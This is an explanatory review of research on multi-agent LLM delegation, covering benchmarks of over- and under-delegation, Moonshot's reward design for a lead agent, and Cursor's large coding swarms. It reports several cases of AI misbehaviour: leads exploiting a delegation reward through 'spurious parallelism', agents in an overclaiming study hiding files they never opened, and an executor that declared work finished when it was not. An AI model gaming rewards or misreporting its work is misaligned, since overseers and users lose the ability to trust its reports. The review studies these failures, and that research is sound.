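As with approving and rejecting work, the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. GPT-5.6 Sol delegated more than 90% of the time whether or not the plan called for it, so its decision hardly depended on the task. About 70% of the pieces of work it delegated matched nothing in the plans. It solved 36 fewer tasks than it did alone and cost $4.20 more per task. Kimi K3, which had the widest gap, solved 17 more tasks than it did alone and cost $0.40 less per task.

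However, needless delegation doesn't account for most of the failures. Qwen-3.8-Max started workers on 60% of the tasks that didn't need them and still gained 10.2 points, partly because some of its workers checked the deliverables and fixed mistakes. Its unnecessary workers mostly made successful runs more expensive. Of the 45 tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol failed only as a lead, Ding and colleagues attribute 33 to faulty or unverified work that spread from one agent to the next. An unnecessary worker can therefore also ruin the result if nobody checks its report.

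Small changes in success rate are weak evidence about the effect of delegation. In 559 of the 1,328 comparisons, the difference came from a run in which the lead started no workers. Those runs differed from the single-agent ones only in their instructions, available tools and chance. MiniMax-M3's gain came mostly from such runs, since it used no workers on 24 of the 26 tasks it solved only as a lead. The harness may also have affected the results, because Ding and colleagues used Moonshot's Kimi Code, which could suit Kimi K3 better than other companies' models.

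The annotators' plans may not be ideal either. When Ding and colleagues required DeepSeek-V4-Flash to follow them, it delegated almost exactly as the annotators wanted but solved about as many of those tasks as it did alone. The benchmark's efficiency and cost scores imply that its successful runs took about 13% fewer critical steps and cost about 3.2 times as much. So for this model at least, "under-delegation" often means forgoing a small gain in speed that would triple the price, a choice many users would be happy to make.

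### Handoffs that never happen or arrive incomplete

An earlier starting point for this research is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They studied traces from seven multi-agent frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 42% were specification issues, 37% were misalignment between agents and 21% were problems verifying the result. Those shares come from an analysis of just over 200 traces. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes the dataset as 1,642 traces labeled by a language model.

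MAST covers what goes wrong once a team is running, so it doesn't measure whether starting the team was a good idea. Cemri and colleagues also argued that "improvements in the base model capabilities will be insufficient" to deal with every type of failure (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026), and that the team's organization matters too. A newer taxonomy, *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), covers agents that work for different people and keep their information private. One of its failures, in which a lead delegates work and then doesn't use what comes back, also occurs in MAST's more ordinary teams.

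*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tests handoffs in a simulated company. Eleven agents work in six departments, and no agent can use another department's core systems. Each of the 300 tasks involves at least two departments, so agents have to delegate. The instructions describe a business goal without saying who should do what. There is no permanent lead. The agent that receives the request passes part of it to another agent, which may delegate in turn. Scores depend on the agents' actions and the resulting changes in the company's databases, not on what the agents report.

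Yu and colleagues found that delegation failed in three ways. Sometimes an agent never made a necessary handoff. Sometimes it made the handoff but left out something the next agent needed, such as the text of an article or the right file. And sometimes it delegated a task before the work that task depended on was ready. For example, a human resources agent might ask the knowledge-base agent to update the parental leave page without including the new wording, or before anyone has settled on it.

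The receiving agent often can't make up for an incomplete handoff. The knowledge-base agent was the weakest of the operational roles, but it did considerably better when it started the task than when it came later in the chain. Some agents carried on despite missing information. When they couldn't find a record to update, often because they searched the wrong field, they created a new one. This is worse than reporting a failure, because the wrong entry stays in the database.

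The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62% of the tasks, compared with 53% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 42% for GPT-5.4. On the 40 workflows with several stages, DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 78% of the stages but completed half of the workflows. It failed 26 stages across the 20 workflows it didn't complete. Under the scoring rules, a failed stage also fails every later one, so at least 14 of the 20 went wrong only at the last stage. GPT-5.4 completed 5% of these workflows, and many of its failures came when it had to send the final messages.

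Yu and colleagues point out that strong models often exceed 80% accuracy in individual roles, and conclude that the main bottleneck is coordination between agents. The accuracy figures only partly support this conclusion, because if three agents each succeed 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all three succeed only 51% of the time, even with perfect handoffs. The traces with missing articles and files are better evidence of a coordination bottleneck.

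Some handoffs fail for more mundane reasons. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examined 944 issues reported by developers and users in 21 projects and found that orchestration and execution problems were the most common. In one issue, a manager agent passed on structured data where the software expected plain text.

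### When the lead has to delegate

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), published in August, requires the lead to delegate every problem. It has 400 problems of eight types, including downloading the correct versions of files, diagnosing software failures and writing long surveys. The lead can't use tools or answer by itself, and it doesn't see all of the material. It must divide the job, write a role for each worker and choose each worker's model from a pool with short descriptions, so lead and workers often run on different models. The benchmark tests whether a lead can delegate well, but it can't detect needless delegation because the lead has no other option.

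GPT-5.4 was the best lead, with an average score of 50.5, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. Kimi K2.5 scored 32.8. The models in the worker pool scored between 18 and 24 on their own, but comparing the leads' scores with these exaggerates the benefit of delegation because the comparison doesn't include GPT-5.4 working alone.

On four of the eight types of problem, Gao and colleagues also tried voting among the models in the worker pool, with no lead. Anthropic's evaluation of its research tool lacked a control group like this. GPT-5.4 leading the workers beat voting by 10 to 14 points, which suggests that a lead adds something beyond the benefit of several attempts, though some of the difference may be because GPT-5.4 is a stronger model than the ones that voted.

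Running more workers at once didn't reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. A language model graded the leads' work and tended to score them lowest on combining the workers' results, and higher on dividing the task and assigning the parts.

### Whether a team is worth its cost

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) compared six published multi-agent designs with a single agent on ten tests of reasoning, coding and tool use. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, filled every role. The designs largely fix the team in advance, so the results are about the value of having a team, not a lead's decision to start one.

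The single agent answered 76.7% of the questions correctly. Only EvoAgent, which repeatedly revises its agents' instructions, did better, scoring 79.7% using 1.27 times as many tokens. ChatEval, in which agents debate, used 4.3 times as many tokens as the single agent and scored 74.9%. Three other team designs used between a third and half of the single agent's tokens, but their accuracy was 7 to 9 points lower.

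A team can lose accuracy by discarding a correct answer. Fu and colleagues compared ChatEval's first and final answers on 371 school maths problems where a comparison was possible. The discussion changed 36 answers from right to wrong and only 6 from wrong to right.

In Jarvis, the design closest to a lead with workers, a controller plans the task and assigns the parts. On GAIA, a test of 165 questions that require searching and reading files, Jarvis with GPT-4.1 answered 46.7% correctly, compared with 37.6% for the single agent, and used fewer tokens. But when Fu and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Qwen3-32B, the single agent did better, with 30.9% to Jarvis's 26.1%. These are single runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but they suggest that a team that helps one model may hurt another.

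### Training a lead to delegate

A lead can also make the opposite mistake and do everything itself. Moonshot encountered this problem, which its technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) calls "serial collapse", while training the model with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. Moonshot trained only the lead and used fixed, earlier versions of the model as workers, because a wrong final answer doesn't show which agent was at fault, and training them all together would have made that harder to work out.

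The reward for an answer has three parts:

*r*PARL = λ₁ × *r*parallel + λ₂ × *r*finish + *r*perf

The first part rewards starting workers, the second rewards finishing a high share of subtasks, and the third rewards success on the task itself. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the first two count.

The second part is included because the first is easy to exploit. A lead rewarded for starting workers can start many without meaningfully dividing the task, which Moonshot calls "spurious parallelism". As a made-up example, suppose each part has a maximum value of 1 and both weights are 0.2. A lead that works alone and succeeds receives 1.0. If it also starts many workers that never finish anything, it gets 1.2, and if it divides the task properly and every worker finishes, it gets 1.4.

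This doesn't fully close the loophole, because a lead whose workers finish trivial subtasks would also earn 1.4. Moonshot therefore reduces both weights to zero during training. By the end, all three leads in the example would earn 1.0, and delegation increases the reward only if it improves the results. Kimi's announcement of the model describes this as encouraging parallel work early and gradually shifting the focus to success.

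Moonshot also limits critical steps instead of total steps, and chooses tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish within the limit. This encourages the lead to learn to work in parallel without explicit instruction. Under this limit, extra workers help little unless they shorten the longest branch.

On a test of broad web searches, the trained lead scored 79.0% for the accuracy and completeness of its findings, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and was up to 4.5 times as fast. The later Kimi K2.6 can direct up to 300 workers, according to Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. However, neither the reward nor the limit on critical steps penalizes the lead for using tokens. This could help explain why Kimi K2.5 ran so many workers in SwarmBench without saving the most time.

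The risk of rewarding delegation for its own sake goes beyond Moonshot. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists several ways that agents can exploit a reward, including idle workers and free-riding, where a worker contributes almost nothing but shares the credit for the team's success.

### Whether overspawning is a fixed trait

The best evidence on this is a comparison in which the model stays the same. Ding and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in four set-ups:

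| Set-up | Starts workers when the plan calls for them | Starts workers when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| General workers: a planner, an explorer and a coder | 47% | 9% |
| Specialist workers, such as a financial analyst or a report builder | 83% | 57% |
| General workers, but the lead must consult the planner first | 84% | 61% |
| General workers, with the annotators' plan in the request | 98% | 1% |

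Needless delegation rose from 9% to 57% when the lead could choose from specialists. A worker described as a report builder probably looks like an obvious choice for any task that ends in a report, even a short one. Requiring a planning step had a similar effect, perhaps because a planner assigned to divide work tends to divide it even when there is no need.

Ding and colleagues recommend specialists because their overall score heavily weights coverage of the annotators' plan. But the general set-up better separates tasks that call for workers from those that don't, with a gap of 38 points compared with 26 for specialists. It fails to delegate more than half of the tasks that call for workers, though this matters less if the main benefit of delegating them is a slightly shorter wait.

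Better information can also improve how a lead uses its workers. Gao and colleagues condensed GPT-5.4's earlier runs into workflows, practical tips and notes on what each worker model is good at, then gave these to four other leads. Scores improved in 14 of 16 cases. In a separate test with GPT-5.4 itself, removing the notes on worker models hurt performance the most.

Overspawning varies between models, and a single model's rate can change with its set-up. With the same specialist workers, over-delegation rates ranged from 9% to 94% across eight models. The 94% was for GPT-5.6 Sol in only one set-up, whose instructions included examples of delegation, and its rate might be much lower with general workers. A developer who changes the model, the worker descriptions or the planning rules can't assume that the old rate still applies.

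## A controlled test with the same model as lead and worker

Benchmarks that compare many leads can't easily show where a team loses accuracy, because the models, the workers and the tasks all vary at once. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) holds most of these constant. It compares a team whose lead and workers all run on the same model with a single instance of that model that has the same search tool. The tasks are very easy to divide, since each one asks for several independent facts.

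### Four set-ups and two kinds of facts

| Set-up | Who answers | Who can search the web |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | One instance, from memory | Nobody |
| Single agent | One instance | That instance |
| Forced delegation | A lead that must send every item to a worker | Only the workers |
| Optional delegation | A lead that may answer an item itself if it knows the answer | Only the workers |

As usual, workers start with only the handoff and return only an answer. The lead is instructed to break the problem into the smallest possible parts and make each part self-contained. Its instructions also describe the workers as specialists in factual questions, but they don't cover sources or output format, so the lead gets little of the handoff advice that Anthropic built into its research tool. The workers are instructed to search only if they are unsure of an answer.

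The four models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. A model's training data ends at a cutoff date, which for these models falls between June 2024 and July 2025 (for Qwen, the July date is its release, so the real cutoff may be earlier). Each of the four datasets has a set of facts from before every model's cutoff and a set from after it:

| Dataset | What each request asks for | Older facts | Recent facts | Requests (older, recent) |
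|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Release years of five books | 2014–2019 | 2026 | 120, 20 |
| Nobel Prizes | Ages of the winners in one category and year | 2014–2019 | 2025–2026 | 34, 12 |
| GDP | Growth rates of four countries | 2019 | 2025 | 30, 30 |
| Products | Launch years of four award-winning products | 2021 | 2026 | 30, 30 |

A model may remember the older facts, but it has to look up the recent ones. Without tools, the models answered 53% of the older items correctly and 1% of the recent ones.

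The call limits depend on the number of items in a request, *n*. A single agent can make 2*n* searches and open 3*n* pages. A lead can call workers 2*n* times, and each worker can make two searches and open three pages. For five books, the single agent has 10 searches and 15 pages. A team has up to 20 searches and 30 pages, twice as many, but they are split across 10 worker calls. A single agent that finds four of the books with one search each can use its remaining six searches on the fifth. A lead can also send several workers after the fifth book, but each one starts without information about what the others tried.

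### Accuracy on older and recent facts

| Set-up | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

On older facts, forced delegation did about as well as the single agent. On recent facts, forced delegation scored 9 points lower than the single agent, and optional delegation scored 11 points lower.

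Four models, four datasets and two periods give 32 comparisons between each form of delegation and the single agent. Forced delegation was worse in 21, better in 10 and tied in 1. Optional delegation was worse in 22, better in 7 and tied in 3. Many of these differences are small, and the recent datasets contain only 12 to 30 requests each, so the counts are weaker evidence than they might seem.

The largest losses are much larger than chance would explain. On GDP growth in 2025, GPT-5 scored 0.89 as a single agent, 0.43 with optional delegation and 0.35 with forced delegation. For the same groups of countries in 2019, it scored 1.00 alone and 0.98 with forced delegation. The fall from 0.89 to 0.35 accounts for more than a third of the average gap between forced delegation and the single agent on recent facts, so the average overstates the loss for most of the other models. GPT-5's score on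 recent books also fell, from 0.91 to 0.60.

Optional delegation did worse than forced delegation in most cases, partly because leads relied too much on memory. They answered 21% of items without calling a worker. For example, gpt-oss-120b answered from memory that *The Room on Rue Amélie* came out in 2021 and credited it to the wrong author. When it had to delegate, it got the correct year, 2018.

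Forced delegation helped Qwen in six of its eight conditions, by as much as 25 points on recent products. Claude also gained on some older facts, rising from 0.73 to 0.89 on products. A rule proposed by Kim and colleagues may explain these gains. Yang and Shi (2026) describe and test it in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* It predicts that a team helps when the single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurts when it succeeds more often. This fits some of Qwen's results. Working alone, Qwen scored between 0.28 and 0.39 on both GDP sets and on recent Nobel Prizes, and forced delegation added 4 to 11 points to each. But the rule doesn't explain Qwen's rise from 0.82 to 1.00 on older Nobel Prizes or Claude's gain on products, because both started well above 45%.

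Yang and Shi found no support for the rule in customer service. They gave one model all three roles in a team: a lead that talks to the customer, an agent that operates the company's database, and an adviser on company policy. They based the team's token budget on how many tokens a single agent had used. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the two comparisons where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. However, the lead had to plan without seeing descriptions of the database agent's tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the lead's data-change orders exactly as written. The team may therefore have done worse mostly because the lead didn't know what its workers could do.

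### How a novel became a song

One request included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, as the lead, asked a worker for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The worker answered 2015, which is correct for the song but doesn't answer the user's question.

The original request was ambiguous. Stojanovska and colleagues give the example "Determine the release year for each of the following", followed by a list of titles, with no mention of books. The list is a clue, because someone who recognizes one title as a novel can guess that the others are too. A single agent has this clue throughout its search, but a worker that receives only one title doesn't. The instruction to make each part self-contained may also encourage the lead to fill in details it doesn't have.

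These additions are useful when the lead knows the book. Naming Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring* helped a worker find the right book. Under forced delegation, when GPT-5 added a description of the type of work, it was correct for 93% of older books but only 6% of recent ones, where the worker most needs an accurate description. As a single agent writing its own searches, it was correct for 91% of older books and 63% of recent ones. Leads also added more information to their handoffs than single agents added to their searches.

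A single agent can recover from a bad guess more easily than a worker can. If it searches for a song and the results show a new novel, it can check the original request, which never mentioned a song. A worker has only the handoff, so it can't tell which details came from the user and which ones the lead made up. For *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, the GPT-5 lead asked its worker for the release year of the most notable film or short film with that title. The worker found evidence of the novel three times in its search results but still guessed 1913, and the lead used that as the final answer.

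Leads can also make the opposite mistake of leaving out what they know. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, describes a lead that was told exactly how attached files would arrive. The worker writing the software saw only what the lead put in each message, and leads did not always pass on these details.

### Blocked pages and wasted searches

Websites often block automated visitors. With a single agent, 13% of attempts to open a page failed with a "forbidden" error, compared with 17% under forced delegation and 20% under optional delegation. On the items where this happened, single agents still answered 73% correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation.

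A single agent sees the error and can try another site, but a lead learns about it only if the worker mentions it. In one GDP task, the lead told a worker to get the figure from the World Bank's website, which blocked the worker. The worker didn't report this, so the lead kept sending requests that ran into the same obstacle. Specifying a source is normally good handoff practice, but here it made the task impossible.

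The gap of about 20 points on these items is roughly twice the gap on recent facts overall. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that hidden errors do some harm, because the blocked items differed between set-ups and some may have been harder for other reasons. The gap is smaller on items where pages opened but contained no readable text. Single agents answered 60% of those items correctly, compared with 50% under forced delegation and 45% under optional delegation.

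Agents also wasted searches by repeating earlier ones in different words. For example, gpt-oss-120b searched for "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" and then for "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". A language model acting as judge compared 5,577 pairs of consecutive searches about the same item and classified 9% as the same search. The rate was 7% for single agents and 11% under delegation. Most of the difference came from GPT-5, whose rate rose from 8% to 19%. A repeated search also matters more for a worker, because it has only two searches.

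Occasionally a lead didn't divide the work properly. One lead, for example, gave a worker five book titles at once, leaving it two searches and three page visits for all five. gpt-oss-120b did this most often, but no more than 4.5% of its handoffs named more than one item.

### Which answers the leads questioned

Stojanovska and colleagues count a challenge whenever the lead expresses doubt about a worker's answer or gives a different one, even if it ends up using the worker's answer. Claude and Qwen mostly challenged, while the two OpenAI models rarely challenged but often re-delegated.

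The results include how often leads responded this way to all answers and to correct ones, but not to wrong ones. The formula for approval rates given earlier makes a rough estimate possible, with challenges taking the place of rejections. Suppose workers were wrong on 25% of older facts and 35% of recent ones, which is about how often the teams' final answers were wrong. For older facts, the share of wrong answers that leads challenged is then (2.6% − 0.75 × 0.3%) / 0.25, or about 10%. The same calculation works for re-delegation:

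| Lead's response | Facts | All answers | Correct answers | Wrong answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Older | 2.6% | 0.3% | 10% |
| Challenge | Recent | 3.2% | 0.2% | 9% |
| Re-delegation | Older | 6.6% | 6.4% | 7% |
| Re-delegation | Recent | 8.6% | 8.8% | 8% |

When leads challenged an answer, they usually had good reason to, but they seem to have let about nine out of ten wrong answers pass without comment. Re-delegation hardly depended on whether the answer was wrong, much like the random rejections by lead B in the earlier example. The estimates depend on the assumed error rates, but the contrast between challenges and re-delegation is fairly robust. If workers were wrong only half as often, leads would have challenged 17% to 19% of wrong answers and still re-delegated only about 8% of them.

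GPT-5 re-delegated up to 54% of its tasks on GDP growth in 2019, even though 97% to 98% of its final answers there were correct, so the extra calls could hardly improve the result. Asking again can be a sensible check if the second answer is independent of the first, but here the second worker runs on the same model and may receive the same mistaken handoff. A second worker asked about the Lord Huron song would also answer 2015, leaving the lead with two matching wrong answers.

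Challenges also sometimes did harm. A gpt-oss-120b worker correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The lead thought it was 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." Both agents were the same model, so neither had more expertise, but the worker could search while the lead was relying on memory.

The leads probably couldn't have judged much better with what they had. They couldn't tell from a year alone whether the worker had read it on the publisher's page or guessed it. If the worker had also returned the title, the author and a sentence from its source, the lead would have spotted the song immediately.

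### Why extra instructions helped little

Stojanovska and colleagues tried to fix two of these problems by changing the agents' instructions. The first change told agents not to repeat a search in different words. On the books dataset, Qwen's share of repeated searches fell from 19.4% to 17.7%, while GPT-5's rose from 4.4% to 6.6%. Neither model searched less often. The instruction forbids repeating a search but doesn't help the agent think of a better one, and an agent that had a better idea would probably have used it already.

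The second change told workers to report any page they couldn't open, along with its address. The test used recent GDP questions:

| Model and set-up | Original instructions | Workers report failed pages | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, optional delegation | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5, forced delegation | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| gpt-oss-120b, optional delegation | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
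| gpt-oss-120b, forced delegation | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

GPT-5 recovered about a sixth of the accuracy it had lost by delegating, and gpt-oss-120b got worse. Some of this is probably noise, since there were only 30 requests and three of the four new scores fall within the 95% confidence intervals of the old ones.

Even if a worker reports a failed page perfectly, the lead has limited options. It can't open another page itself, so it has to start another worker, which begins again with two searches and knows about the first attempt only if the lead describes it. Reporting failures also doesn't correct wrong assumptions in the handoff.

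The obvious rules for the other problems have drawbacks. Banning added details would have prevented the song error, but it would also have excluded the author's name that helped with *Sebring*. Requiring leads to accept every answer would have kept the correct date for *A Gathering of Shadows*, but workers make mistakes too, especially when several books share a title. Giving the lead each worker's full record would fill its context window, although it would also reveal failed pages and weak sources.

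A less drastic option is to include the user's exact words in every handoff and label the lead's additions as guesses, though the experiment didn't test this. The worker on *The Calamity Club* could then have seen that "film" was the lead's guess. This would add a few dozen tokens per worker.

### Harder tasks and newer models

This experiment barely tests the main advantage of delegation, which is that each worker starts with a fresh context window, because looking up four or five facts is unlikely to overload a single agent's window. Stojanovska and colleagues also measured accuracy and the number of tool calls, but not how long users wait. Their leads can't search, whereas Anthropic tells the lead in its research tool to investigate briefly before writing any handoffs. One search by the lead might have established that *The Night We Met* was a novel.

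Using the same model throughout makes the comparison cleaner, but it leaves open whether a different worker would catch more of the lead's mistakes. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) offers a hint from teams that debate without a lead. On a web-search benchmark, teams that mixed stronger and weaker Anthropic models scored 0.47, while teams of only the stronger models scored 0.37. With Google's models, mixing made almost no difference.

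All four models in the experiment also date from 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports better results for teams on BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find information. A lead with subagents scored 2.8 points higher than the best single agent. Ten copies that all saw the full question scored 93.6%, 3.1 points higher than the best single agent, and were 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a 10-million-token budget. The subagents, like the workers in *Lost in Delegation*, saw only the lead's instructions. But this lead kept its own search tools, its subagents could send it messages while they worked, and each agent could use up to a million tokens. These differences all favour the newer team, so the results don't show how much of the improvement comes from the model.

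Delegation also helped in a test where the main difficulty was the amount of reading. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked six models from the Claude 5 and GPT-5.6 families to review collections of files, some with hundreds of documents. They required subagents in half of the 1,200 runs and prohibited them in the rest. The workers did not necessarily run on the lead's model. With subagents, the agents opened an average of 97.3% of the files, up from 86.9% without them, and reported 69.6% of the planted defects, up from 49.9%. Every model improved on both measures. A list of files leaves much less room for misunderstanding than a book title, which may be why handoffs did less damage here.

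The final reports were still unreliable. Among reviews that left some files unopened, the share that hid the gap rose from 80.7% without subagents to 93.8% with them. But far fewer reviews were incomplete with subagents, so misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to about 31%. Smyth and colleagues pool what the lead and its workers read, so the figures don't show which agent was responsible for a false claim. A lead may say its team read everything only because no worker mentioned skipping a file.

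Opus 5 shows early signs of a related weakness. Before releasing it, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the safety assessment with the company's internal discussions. The review showed that the draft omitted internal reports and preliminary measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can pass its subagents' claims on to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it planned to include multi-agent settings in future assessments.

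## Large coding teams with and without a lead: Cursor and Anthropic

Building a large program is a harder test of delegation than having one lead and a handful of workers look up a few facts, because the work lasts for days and the pieces have to fit together. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, put hundreds of agents on one program and found that the agents needed a hierarchy. Anthropic ran teams of up to 80 agents and found that naming one of them chief executive changed little.

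### Twenty equal agents and one shared file

Wilson Lin, the engineer behind Cursor's project, described the first attempts in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026. Cursor began with equal agents because planning ahead seemed too rigid for a project that nobody yet knew how to divide. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that no two agents claimed the same task, and the others had to wait until it released the lock.

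Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and some failed while holding it. Others changed the file without locking it. Even when the locks worked, 20 agents got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

Cursor then tried a simpler rule, under which any agent could read the file but its update would fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. None took responsibility for getting a whole feature to work. Each choice was reasonable on its own, because a small change is less likely to conflict with another agent's work, but the project went for long periods without progress.

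Larger teams can make this worse. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different user to serve and had the agents share one limited computing budget. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that acted at least once was 66% in teams of four and 10% in teams of sixteen.

### Planners, sub-planners, workers and a judge

Cursor's solution was to assign planning and execution to different agents. In the January account, planners explore the code and create tasks, and they can start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker completes one task without communicating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts fresh.

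Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases* (February 2026), shows that it took several attempts to get there:

| Design | Who was in charge | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | Nobody | Agents waited for locks and avoided hard tasks |
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | An executor, following a plan written in advance | Every round waited for the slowest worker, and the plan couldn't adapt |
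| Continuous executor with workers | One agent that planned, assigned, reviewed and merged | It paused at random, did the work itself, assigned too few tasks and declared success early |
| Planners, sub-planners and workers | A root planner, with sub-planners for parts of the project | Some errors and duplicated effort, which Cursor accepted |

The continuous executor's failure is the most instructive, because it was a lead with plenty of authority. It had to plan, explore, research, start tasks, check on workers, review and edit code, merge the results and decide when the project was finished. Cursor concluded that this was too much for one agent. In the final design, the root planner writes no code and isn't told which worker picks up a task.

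Each worker in this design has its own copy of the code. When it finishes, it sends a report, which Cursor calls a handoff, to the planner that requested the task. The report covers what the worker did, its concerns, unexpected findings and any departures from the task. This is much more than the bare answers that leads received in *Lost in Delegation*. The planner can respond with new tasks, even if it had considered its part finished, but it doesn't have to approve the worker's changes before they are added to the shared code.

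The two accounts differ on whether the working system had a judge. The January account includes one, while the February account says Cursor removed it when introducing the continuous executor, because agents were reasonably good at following instructions to completion. That executor then began reporting that it had finished when it hadn't, the kind of mistake a judge is meant to catch. The February description of the final design has no judge, so it's unclear whether one was present when the agents built Cursor's best-known project, a web browser.

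Cursor also assigned different models to different roles. It found GPT-5.2 a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, even though OpenAI had trained the latter specifically for coding. Claude Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts.

The planners still depended on the instructions people gave them. When Cursor asked for "spec implementation", meaning that the browser should follow published web standards, agents spent time on features that few websites use. Planners told to generate many tasks produced only a few, but asking for 20 to 100 worked much better. A vague instruction wastes far more effort with hundreds of workers than with three.

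### Why Cursor removed its integrator

An earlier version of the system included an integrator, an agent that checked quality across the whole project and resolved conflicts between workers' changes. Hundreds of workers had to send their changes through it, and it quickly became a bottleneck. Cursor tried rewriting the integrator's prompt, then removed the integrator, reasoning that workers could already handle conflicts themselves.

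The system peaked at about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour, which would have given a single integrator 3.6 seconds for each one. The integrator could have either approved changes without really reading them or read them and held up the other agents.

Cursor also stopped requiring every commit to be free of errors. Under that rule, a typo could stop the whole system, because many agents would leave their tasks to fix it and get in each other's way. Cursor instead accepted a small, steady rate of errors and suggested having an agent clean up a separate copy of the code before any release.

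Cursor deliberately gave up the integrator's checks for speed. It doesn't report the integrator's detection rate or false-alarm rate, so readers can't tell how many faults the integrator had been catching. Its removal shows that one checker can't keep up with hundreds of workers, but not that the checks were worthless.

### How good the browser was

The agents wrote the browser, FastRender, in about a week, producing over a million lines of code. Willison (2026) reports in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, from an interview with Lin, that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak, with roughly 300 on each machine. Nobody could steer a run once it had started. Lin said most commits didn't conflict with other agents' work because the planners were good at keeping tasks from overlapping.

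Two days after Cursor's announcement, an outside reviewer, embedding-shapes (2026), reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code didn't compile, meaning it couldn't be turned into a working program. The reviewer checked the latest 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor's tolerance for errors may explain this, because if hundreds of agents each break something for a few minutes, something is nearly always broken.

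Cursor soon fixed the build. Willison got the browser running on January 19 and found that pages were legible and mostly correct, with obvious glitches such as a huge plus icon near Google's search button (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). One agent had turned off JavaScript, which most modern websites need, because other agents were still working on it. Cursor never meant the browser for everyday use, and one of its engineers told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today" (*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, 2026).

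The code was poorly structured. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of the systems the firm sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. A typical change would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. The firm sells the tool it used, so it benefits from finding problems, but it rates other companies' software with the same model.

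A much smaller project makes it harder to credit the hierarchy with the success of Cursor's browser. Willison (2026) describes how embedding-shapes spent three days directing a single Codex agent and produced a basic browser in 20,000 lines. It displayed Willison's blog well, apart from a missing image. The projects aren't equivalent, because Cursor's agents were attempting far more of the web standards. But a skilled person guided the single agent throughout, and that may have helped more than hundreds of extra workers would have.

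### A hierarchy that still duplicated work

Cursor's later experiment gives better evidence about the harness. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) compares the old system with a new one on the same task, using the same models and time limit. The agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. Cursor then ran tests the agents didn't know about.

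After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. Both systems had planners and workers. The difference was largest when Grok 4.5 filled both roles:

| Grok 4.5 as planner and worker | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Time before Cursor stopped counting | Under 2 hours (paused) | 4 hours |
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
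| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages the code was divided into | 54 | 9 |

A merge conflict occurs when two agents change the same part of a file in incompatible ways. The old system also produced about 70 times as many commits as the new one in its first two hours, so counting commits would have made it look far more productive.

One cause was what Cursor calls "split-brain" design, in which two planners, unaware of each other, build the same component in different ways. The old Grok run ended up with three separate SQL packages. A hierarchy with many planners can therefore have the same problem among its planners that a team without planners has among its workers. Cursor now requires planners to make design decisions themselves and to ensure that no two branches of the work decide the same question. Agents also record decisions in shared documents.

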